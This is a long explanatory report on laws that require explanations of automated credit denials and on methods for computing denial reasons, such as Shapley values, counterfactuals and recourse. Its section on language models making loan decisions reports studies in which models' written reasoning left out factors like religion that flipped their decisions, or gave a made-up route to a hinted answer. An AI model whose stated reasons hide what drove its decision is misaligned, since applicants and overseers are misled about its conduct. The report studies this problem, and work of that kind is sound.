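The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public agencies across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, present their side and contest the result. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

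The word "solely" long left a gap in the law's coverage of lending. A credit bureau could argue that it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the credit bureau then has to explain the score. US law instead makes the lender responsible for explaining the decision.

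Under the ruling, a score doesn't count as the decision if, for example, a bank gives it little weight and refuses someone because of low income. Colorado's test is easier to meet because the software only has to affect the result and be more than a trivial factor.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the same court explained in February 2025 what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In effect, the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough.

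The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. A country can't pass a blanket rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure. This is stricter than Colorado's law, which lets the business withhold a trade secret if it tells the person that it is doing so.

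The GDPR's main weakness for someone who has just been denied is that they get this explanation only if they ask for it. The organization then normally has a month to answer and can take two more months in complex cases.

### The EU's consumer credit directive

EU Directive 2023/2225, which applies from November 20, 2026, requires lenders to tell applicants about some of these rights when rejecting them. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. Each member country implements it through national law, so the exact wording of the duties varies.

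Under Article 18, a lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain the consumer's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal.

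These rights apply when the assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas the GDPR uses the word "solely", so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve each rejection. If the lender rejected the application because of a credit database search, Article 19 also requires the lender to give the consumer its result, details of the database and the categories of data considered.

Article 18 also requires lenders, "where applicable", to refer rejected applicants to accessible debt advice. The US notice rules for credit have no equivalent. Advice could help someone who is applying for a new loan to pay old ones. It is less relevant to a 22-year-old whose only problem is a short credit history, and if she is referred to a debt counselor without being told the reason, she might think she owes too much. The referral works best alongside a specific reason, but under the directive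 the consumer has to ask for the full explanation.

### The AI Act and the UK's reform

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system that the act classifies as high-risk, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, deciding on essential public benefits, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance.

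The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A rejected borrower can usually rely on the credit directive. Article 86 would help more when an official cuts someone's benefits after reading an AI system's recommendation. The official's involvement may take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the person could still ask what part the AI played in the decision.

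The EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponed rules include the requirement that organizations tell people when they use such a system in decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules' definition of a high-risk system, so in practice people probably can't rely on it before December 2, 2027.

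The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions and took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, though restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must give the person information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

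In the UK, a decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it, so the rules still apply when an employee approves every result without looking. The EU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet doesn't bind British courts, though they may consider it. The right to learn the principles a company actually applied is therefore less certain for a rejected applicant in London than for one in Vienna.

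### What each law makes the message contain

| Law | When it applies | What the institution must tell the person unasked | What the person can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software materially influences an adverse outcome | Within 30 days, the decision, the software's role, how to learn more, and the rights to correction and human review | The software's name, version and developer, the types and sources of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
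| California's regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use, how the software works, the kinds of data that affect it, and the rights to opt out and get information | How the software used their data, its output, and how the business used that output |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | No specific message at the time of denial, although general privacy notices must mention such decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied, and usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
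| EU consumer credit directive | A lender rejects a consumer's application | The rejection, any referral to debt advice, any use of automated processing, the right to human assessment and how to contest | A clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of the assessment and decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision rests on a high-risk system's output, in practice from December 2027 | That the organization uses such a system, under a separate article | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
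| UK's 2025 reform | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest |

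## How the reasons for a denial are computed

US credit law requires a lender to give its real reasons for a denial, but largely leaves the lender to work out what they are. If the denial came from a decision model, the lender has to calculate the reasons. Several methods are defensible, and they sometimes give different answers.

### Reasons from a scorecard

The simplest decision model is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 200 and a man scores 150. More points are always better, and his 40 points for recent delinquency are fewer than he would have received without late payments. Card utilization is the share of his credit card limits that he is using.

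| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | His shortfall | Average of all applicants | His shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in job | 30 | 35 | 5 | 52 | 22 |
| Recent delinquency | 40 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 35 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 | 232 | 82 |

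The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. If the lender in the example gives three reasons, it will name utilization, length of history and delinquency under the first method, and utilization, time in job and length of history under the second.

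Both letters are lawful, but only one would prompt him to check his credit report for a late payment he never made. The comparison with people who just passed seems better suited to explaining a denial. Those people averaged only 5 points more than he did for time in job, so that factor explains little of why they passed and he didn't. A fourth reason would bring the lists closer together. The comparison with people who just passed would add time in job, and the comparison with everyone would produce a tie between delinquency and inquiries.

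The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. The examples date from 1982, and the CFPB acknowledged in its archived post on machine learning that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models. On a scorecard, each factor earns the same points regardless of the rest of the application. In a machine-learning model, high utilization might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one, so the lender has no fixed points to subtract.

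### Shapley values

The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted the idea to credit denials at the bank Wells Fargo. The factors are the players, and the lender divides among them the difference in estimated risk between the rejected applicant and an approved one, who serves as the baseline.

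The lender starts with the baseline's record and replaces its values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how much each replacement raises the risk score. The results depend on the order of replacement, so the lender repeats the process for every possible order and averages the results for each factor.

Suppose a model uses two factors, the share of card limits used (utilization) and the length of credit history, and a higher score means more risk. The baseline is a person with 30% utilization and a ten-year history, who scores 10. The applicant has 90% utilization and a two-year history, and scores 40. Someone with 90% utilization and a ten-year history would score 20, and someone with 30% utilization and a two-year history would score 14.

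| Order of replacement | Utilization adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization, then history | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| History, then utilization | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average, which is the Shapley value | 18 | 12 |

On its own, utilization would add 10 points and the short history would add 4. The other 16 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally, which gives utilization 18 points and the short history 12. These add up to 30, the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline, and utilization is the leading reason.

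For a model with K factors, the Shapley value of factor k is:

> φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S with k) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include k, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The term f(S) is the risk score of a record that has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the others. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. That share is one half for each row of the table above.

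The calculation needs 2^K scores for K factors, so two factors need four scores, six need 64 and 20 need more than a million. Nair and colleagues keep it manageable by using models in which factors interact only in groups of two or three.

On a scorecard, the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is a difference in points. If the lender in the first example averaged the results over everyone who just passed, it would get the same shortfalls of 25, 15, 10, 5 and 0. The method therefore extends one of the commentary's examples to more complicated models, which gives lenders a good argument for using it. Much of the research uses a related method called SHAP, which compares the applicant with an average over a whole population and so is closer to the commentary's comparison with all applicants.

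### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can affect which reasons appear. Suppose the lender in the two-factor example had instead chosen an approved person with 30% utilization and a two-year history, who scores 14. The difference would then be 26 points, all from utilization. The short history would no longer be listed as a reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

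According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a baseline with nearly perfect values, but a typical one, such as the median, would be more reasonable. The closest record that passes would be the most favorable baseline for the applicant, because it shows the smallest change that would have been enough. However, the lender only estimates where the line between passing and failing lies, and it may find its letters hard to explain if every applicant has a different baseline. In their case study, the researchers used a baseline better than 75% of applicants on each factor.

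Shanklin and colleagues argue persuasively that a baseline near the pass mark suits a denial notice best, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. A near-perfect baseline shows how the applicant differs from an ideal customer, so someone who narrowly failed could be told about weaknesses that most approved borrowers share.

But a lender that compares rejected applicants only with people who barely passed still has to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo method, and Burakov tested this choice in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained a machine-learning model on each and set the pass mark to reject the riskiest 20%. They calculated Shapley values for 400 rejected applicants in each set, comparing each applicant with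 50 people who had barely passed. When they picked the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of 50 at random, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants.

Errors in the model mattered much less. The researchers had written the simulation, so they knew the true formula for each person's risk. When they held the comparison group fixed, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants.

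The paper describes one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit and had an account at least 90 days past due. In the table, a positive number means the factor raised the applicant's estimated risk compared with the group. Smaller factors account for the rest of the total.

| Factor | Compared with 50 random people who barely passed | Compared with the 50 most similar |
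|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of their card limits on average, so card borrowing could not explain why they passed. But only about half of them had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits. Card borrowing would therefore be the first reason listed in a letter based on the similar group, but would not appear in one based on the random group.

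The figure of 0.40 for the age of the credit file would mislead almost anyone. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, which normally helps. But in this simulation, a short history lowers the estimated risk of people who use much of their available credit, so a long one counted against the applicant. A lender could accurately list "length of credit history" as the second reason and wouldn't have to say whether the history was too long or too short. The applicant would naturally assume it was too short.

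Sudjianto and Burakov built this effect into the simulation on purpose. A real lender can prevent it by constraining its model so that, for example, a longer history never raises the estimated risk. Nair and colleagues recommend such constraints for credit models.

The random group fits the commentary's wording better, because the commentary refers to the average of people at or just above the pass mark, not only those who resemble the applicant. Comparing the applicant with similar people may be more informative for the applicant, but a lender that does so might struggle to show that its results are "substantially similar" if the leading reason changes for a third of the people it rejects.

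### Factors that interact or overlap

Shapley values split the effect of two interacting factors equally, which can leave both off a short list of reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card utilization together add 4 units of risk but add none separately. Delinquency adds 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to history and utilization, so a letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting a mistaken utilization figure alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

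A lender could instead rank each factor by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed. That approach fails when an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger the same penalty. If a model penalizes anyone with a bankruptcy or a foreclosure, and an applicant has both, removing just one doesn't change the score, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle which approach is right. Listing four reasons would solve the problem in their example, but not always in a larger model.

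Inputs can also overlap. Suppose a model has three fields that record late payments, and the Shapley values attribute a loss of 4 points to each of them and 6 points to time in job. If the lender ranks the fields separately, time in job comes first, although late payments lowered the applicant's score by 12 points in total. To avoid this, lenders group related fields into one reason.

Grouping also prevents comparisons with people who couldn't exist. A person's card utilization is their balance divided by their limit, so if the lender replaces only the balance, the three figures no longer agree. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together. In a test on real home-equity credit records, they put 21 fields into six groups.

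The lender has to group the fields before calculating Shapley values, because a group's value generally differs from the sum of the values that standard software computes for each field. A large value for "card borrowing" doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, so the lender needs a more exact name to meet its duty to be specific. Under an appendix to Regulation B, for example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The CFPB cited this example in a 2023 circular that it has since withdrawn, but the appendix still applies.

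Overlap also means that an accurate reason for a score can be a weak sign of real risk. Late payments, new applications for credit and high card use often occur together because a person is short of money. In the simulation, card borrowing accounted for an average of 0.42 units of the difference between rejected applicants and people who barely passed. But it added only 0.19 units of evidence that a person would default once the rest of their record was known. The two figures use different comparisons, so the gap between them doesn't measure an error in the model. It does show why a lender should report the factors its model scored, rather than the ones it thinks best predict default.

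### Testing the explanation tools

Several companies sell software that produces these explanations. Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested such tools at Stanford with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The team built a range of credit models and applied tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, as well as several open-source tools. According to FinRegLab, the team checked, among other things, whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same model.

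Comparing the reasons that two tools produce for the same denial can alert a lender to a problem. If the reasons differ, someone needs to find out why. The cause may be a mistake or a difference in the tools' baselines. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reasons are right, because both tools may use the same unsuitable baseline.

Results can also change when a lender applies the same method to different models. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), researchers trained various models on credit card data from Taiwan and used SHAP to rank the variables in each. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks across models, while the ranks of the others varied considerably. The researchers concluded that a variable with an unstable rank may be a poor basis for a denial notice.

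That conclusion is slightly too strong. A notice has to explain the model that rejected the applicant, and if a retrained model relies on different variables, its true reasons are different too. But the finding suggests that the later reasons on a list are more likely than the first to change when a lender updates its model. An applicant who addresses the third reason and reapplies a year later may find that it no longer matters much.

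A lender can also test an explanation against its model, but the tests measure different things. One test keeps only the named factors and checks whether they are enough to produce the same result. Another removes the named factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a letter lists only the bankruptcy for the applicant who had both a bankruptcy and a foreclosure. That explanation passes the first test because the bankruptcy alone triggers the penalty, but it fails the second because the foreclosure would trigger the penalty anyway. A third test checks whether the numbers assigned to the factors correctly predict how the score changes when the inputs change. A vendor that calls its explanations "faithful" should say which test they passed.

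### When a language model makes the decision

A lender could also ask a large language model to approve or reject a loan application. Many such models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is also output from the model, and it can leave out something that changed the decision. A lender that copies the reasons for a denial from it may therefore miss one.

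*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven language models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model suggested factors that might matter and rewrote the applications in pairs that differed in only one factor. The researchers then looked for factors that significantly changed the approval rate but that the tested model gave as a justification in at most 30% of the responses where its decision had flipped.

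| Version that models approved more often | Number of models | Increase in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The applicant is proficient in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| The application has a formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| The applicant belongs to an ethnic minority or has a name that suggests it | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| The applicant belongs to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

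In one pair of applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a reason in either response. Across applications where religion changed its decision, it cited religion in 12.4% of responses.

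A denial letter based on that reasoning would give the debt-to-income ratio as the reason and hide an illegal one, even if nobody at the lender intended to deceive.

The effects were small, so these factors probably made no difference to most of the decisions. But a lender can't tell from the reasoning which denials they did affect. The direction of the effects is also uncertain, because the rewritten applications may have differed in other ways. The method seems sound, since it detected 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers created by instructing a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants without disclosing it. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

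Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did. In the loan task, it sometimes said that a characteristic was irrelevant to the decision. The researchers counted this as mentioning the characteristic, but the claim of irrelevance could be false.

Other experiments have asked language models to explain decisions based on tables of financial data. AlMarri, Marti and Juhasz (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had language models predict loan defaults without any training examples, and found that their explanations often failed to match the factors identified using SHAP. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), models' accounts of how each factor affected their predictions were right only slightly more than half the time on average. SHAP isn't a perfect standard, because its results depend on choices such as the baseline.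 But in some cases a model described a factor as raising its prediction when, according to SHAP, that factor strongly lowered it, and this is harder to attribute to the choice of baseline.

The same problem appears outside lending. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a normal solution, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and made up an intermediate value that led to it. Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. Loan applications also don't contain such hints.

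Reasoning can also be incomplete without stating anything false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which a model's reasoning omitted important parts of its decision. In a denial notice, such an omission can be as serious as a false reason, because a lender must not leave out a principal reason.

There is also evidence that models' explanations help predict their decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers asked other models to predict what a model would do in a slightly changed situation. Seeing the model's explanation of its original decision raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But some explanations were highly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model changed its choice when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, which contradicted the explanation it had given. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation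 for the same question was similarly misleading. A modest average improvement is useful to researchers, but it does not ensure that each applicant gets the accurate reason for denial they are entitled to.

Training may help. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning an added piece of information if and only if that information changed the decision. This is close to what a lender needs, but the lender would still have to check that the training had worked on its own loan applications.

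### What a lender would have to do

The commentary has one rule for scoring systems and another for human judgment, which refers to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". It has none written for language models, and a model that reads a whole file fits neither description well. But both rules require the reasons to be accurate, and the evidence above suggests that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to show that they are.

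The lender could test the reasons for a denial by changing parts of the application and running the model again. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) describes a version of this test for data in tables. The researchers ask a model to rank the factors that influenced it, then remove each factor in turn and compare the ranking with what actually changed. A lender can't do this with a human loan officer, who will remember the file, but it can rerun a language model as often as it likes. It would need to repeat the test because the same model may give different answers to the same application.

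Computing the reasons for a denial is harder when the application includes letters or other free text. A lender can remove an income figure, but it can't easily list every feature of a letter that might matter, and it might never think to test whether a formal tone affected the decision. It would also have to decide what the baseline version of a letter looks like.

It is safer to let the language model extract facts from the documents and leave the decision to a scorecard or another model whose reasons the lender can calculate. The language model could then help word those reasons, though it could make errors there too. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) supports a similarly limited role, because language models infer which factors matter partly from general knowledge, while conventional explanation tools work from the credit model itself.

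Even this design can produce a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. If the language model reads a monthly income of $5,400 as $4,500, the scorecard may correctly give income as the reason for the denial. The applicant could spot the mistake if the letter included the figure, but Regulation B doesn't require the lender to include it.

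## Telling people what would change the outcome

A man whose denial letter gives "card utilization" as its first reason will probably pay down his cards. Even if that reason is accurate, he may be denied again, because the letter gives the reasons for the lender's past decision but not the changes that would be enough for approval. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the difference with Mario, a homeowner whose bank refuses him a renovation loan. Mario wants to know which factors led to the refusal and how to improve his chances, and the bank has to do a separate calculation to answer each question.

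### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations after automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000.

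To produce this statement, the lender doesn't have to describe how its model works. It searches for the altered record that is closest to the applicant's real one and gets the desired result:

> minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the altered record, f is the model and y′ is the desired result. The distance d measures how much the two records differ. Wachter and colleagues suggest this formula:

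> d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

The sum covers every factor k. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on that factor. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. The formula also tends to produce answers that change only a few factors, and these answers are easier to explain.

The advice depends on how the lender scales each change. Suppose a woman would qualify with $6,000 more income or one more year in her job. If the typical spread is $5,000 for income and one year for job tenure, dividing each change by its spread gives distances of 1.2 and 1, so the lender tells her about the extra year. At another lender, where incomes typically vary by $10,000, the distances are 0.6 and 1, so she hears about income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal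 Reasons*, object that neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for her.

Wachter and colleagues tested different scales on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores. Without adjustment for scale, the search produced impossible undergraduate averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, it kept the averages the same and changed the exam scores. For Black students it also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one way to change the result. A lender should therefore send a counterfactual along with the principal reasons, not in place of them.

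### From counterfactuals to recourse

A counterfactual can be true and useless. A lender might correctly tell a 25-year-old that it would have approved her if she had opened her first card ten years earlier. Recourse is a set of changes the person can really make that would reverse the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined the search for it this way:

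> minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a stands for the changes, and A(x) is the set of changes feasible for someone with record x. Nobody can lower their age, for example, and a person can go from five credit cards to three but not to half a card. The cost measures how difficult the changes are. In one version, a cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least 25 percentiles on some factor, whichever changes they choose.

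If the search finds no solution, that proves no feasible change would work. If it finds several, the lender can offer a choice. In one test on credit card data, a rejected person could qualify by making a most recent payment of $790 instead of nothing, or by paying $515 and having a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one.

The man in the earlier scorecard example scored 150 and needed 200. Suppose paying down his cards would raise his utilization points from 20 to 55, and his late payment will take 20 fewer points off his score once it is old enough. The other factors stay the same.

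| Factor | Now | After he pays down his cards | After the late payment also ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Time in job | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recent delinquency | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 185 | 205 |

He can act on the first stated reason, but doing so would leave him 15 points short. Waiting without paying would bring him to only 170. He has to do both, and he can't learn that from a list of reasons. If the lender chose three reasons by comparing him with all applicants, the late payment wouldn't appear in the letter, and he wouldn't know that waiting would help.

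### How often the stated reasons would help

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how common this problem might be. They score each factor by the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always leads to approval. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

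The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets. For each person a model rejected, they listed the four factors with the highest SHAP values, as a lender might, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple model similar to a scorecard, as percentages of the people it rejected.

| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together work | No feasible change works | No factor on the SHAP list works by itself |
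|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| German loans (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% |
| Kaggle consumer credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% |

The last column partly reflects the applicants' situations. In the home-equity data, no single change could help 59% of the rejected people, so no list of factors could have included a useful one for them. Among the 41% whom one change could help, SHAP listed at least one useful factor for about 55%, compared with about 73% of the equivalent group in the Kaggle data. LIME, another common explanation method, did worse than SHAP on the home-equity data. Removing factors that nobody can change, such as age, only slightly reduced the share of SHAP lists there without a useful factor, from 77.3% to 70.3%.

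These results show that a lender can't assume applicants can use its list of reasons as advice. The lists may still have been accurate, because a factor can be a principal reason for a denial even if the applicant can't change it.

Naming a useful factor may not be enough without saying how much it must change and in which direction. With a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would qualify by cutting that to 66%, but not to 55%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could qualify through a change in income only if it fell by at least $581. Barocas and colleagues think it unrealistic that a real credit model would reward lower income, and lenders can constrain their models to prevent it, so these odd results are probably rarer in practice than in these tests. The scorecard example has no such results, but its first reason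 is still not enough.

### When no feasible change exists

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) looked for people whom a model would reject whatever they did. For each rejected person, they ran the model on every version of the record that the person could reach. Depending on the dataset and the type of model, between 0.2% and 31.3% of rejected people had no way to qualify. The true share could be higher, because the researchers counted only limits that apply to everyone and ignored illness, family duties and other personal circumstances.

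They also tested two existing tools for generating recourse. The tools proposed impossible changes to between 2.2% and 57.7% of rejected people, mostly because they missed links between factors. For example, a person can't add two years to the age of an account without getting two years older. A lender that passes on such advice automatically could send many people instructions they can't follow.

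Lenders can reduce the number of people left without recourse by comparing models before they start using one. On the home-equity data, two types of model were about equally accurate, but one left 31.3% of rejected applicants without recourse and the other left 22.3%. Cheon and colleagues later reported 53.1% for the second type on the same dataset, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and a lender would have to test its own.

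Whether rejected applicants have recourse, meaning they can change the outcome, also depends on how the model was built. Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse in one credit model to a factor that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggested recording only recent defaults, so that people could eventually qualify. They also trained a model on data that left out everyone under 35. To qualify under that model, the typical rejected young adult had to move 66 percentiles on some factor, compared with 14 under a model trained on data that included young people. Other researchers have built recourse into training, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026).

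Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can't change the result, to avoid misleading them, but US lenders must give reasons to everyone they reject. A better remedy is to give the reasons and add that no change the person can make would be enough. This is true only if the record is correct, so the person may still have grounds to dispute the record.

### Changes that cost too much or backfire

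Barocas and colleagues argue that changing a factor in a model differs from taking an action in real life, which can affect several factors at once. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. She moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender rejects her again. If she had waited for a raise, both factors would have improved, and a raise of less than $5,000 might have been enough. The lender may never have told her that length of employment mattered.

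Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal links between fields out of their method. They argue that one use of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data, where an error in one field doesn't affect the others, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. This is a good defense of counterfactuals for checking a record but a weak one for advice, since acting on advice changes a person's circumstances, which can affect other fields too. Ustun and colleagues suggest a more practical approach: list the factors that must not get worse, or recommend a slightly larger change as a buffer.

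The same change is also harder for some people than for others. A worker who needs her employer's health insurance can't easily leave for a higher salary, and a lender doesn't know that. It could collect more data about her health and family, but Barocas and colleagues call that a privacy disaster. They see more promise in offering several options and letting the person choose. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes methods that account for what a particular person can do. A person can tell an independent assistant about her circumstances without telling the lender, but the assistant doesn't know what the lender's model requires.

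The lender also chooses which outcome its advice would lead to. It might tell a borrower how to qualify for a loan at 25% interest when she could qualify at 12% by paying off debt first. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and perhaps to act in the applicant's best interests when generating them. Without such a duty, the message should at least state which loan and interest rate the applicant would qualify for by meeting its condition.

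### Advice that expires

Many changes take applicants months, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. If the lender in the scorecard example raises its pass mark from 200 to 210, the man who followed its advice and reached 205 gets another denial. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes work on such cases, which researchers call "unfortunate counterfactual events".

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same, because applicants' circumstances may change while they carry it out. If a person's finances are gradually worsening, for instance, the improvement they need keeps growing. A lender could build in a margin by recommending $1,000 more income instead of $100, but *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that no fixed margin is safe against every possible trend. The paper proposes forecasting the person's position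 on the date they expect to finish and calculating the advice for that date. In simulations, this advice stayed valid longer than advice that ignored time. However, the researchers had added the trends to the data themselves, and a real lender would need a good forecast of its own.

Wachter and colleagues propose that lenders could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period, even if the model changes. This moves the risk of a recession or a new model from the applicant to the lender, so lenders would probably make the promise only for short periods and on the condition that nothing else in the application gets worse. A lender that makes no such promise should tell the applicant that the condition may change.

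### Whether to disclose thresholds

Lenders have two main arguments for keeping their thresholds secret. One is that applicants could game them. If the man with the scorecard learned that he needed lower utilization, he could borrow $4,000 from his brother and pay down his cards a week before reapplying. His score would rise even though he still owed the same amount in total.

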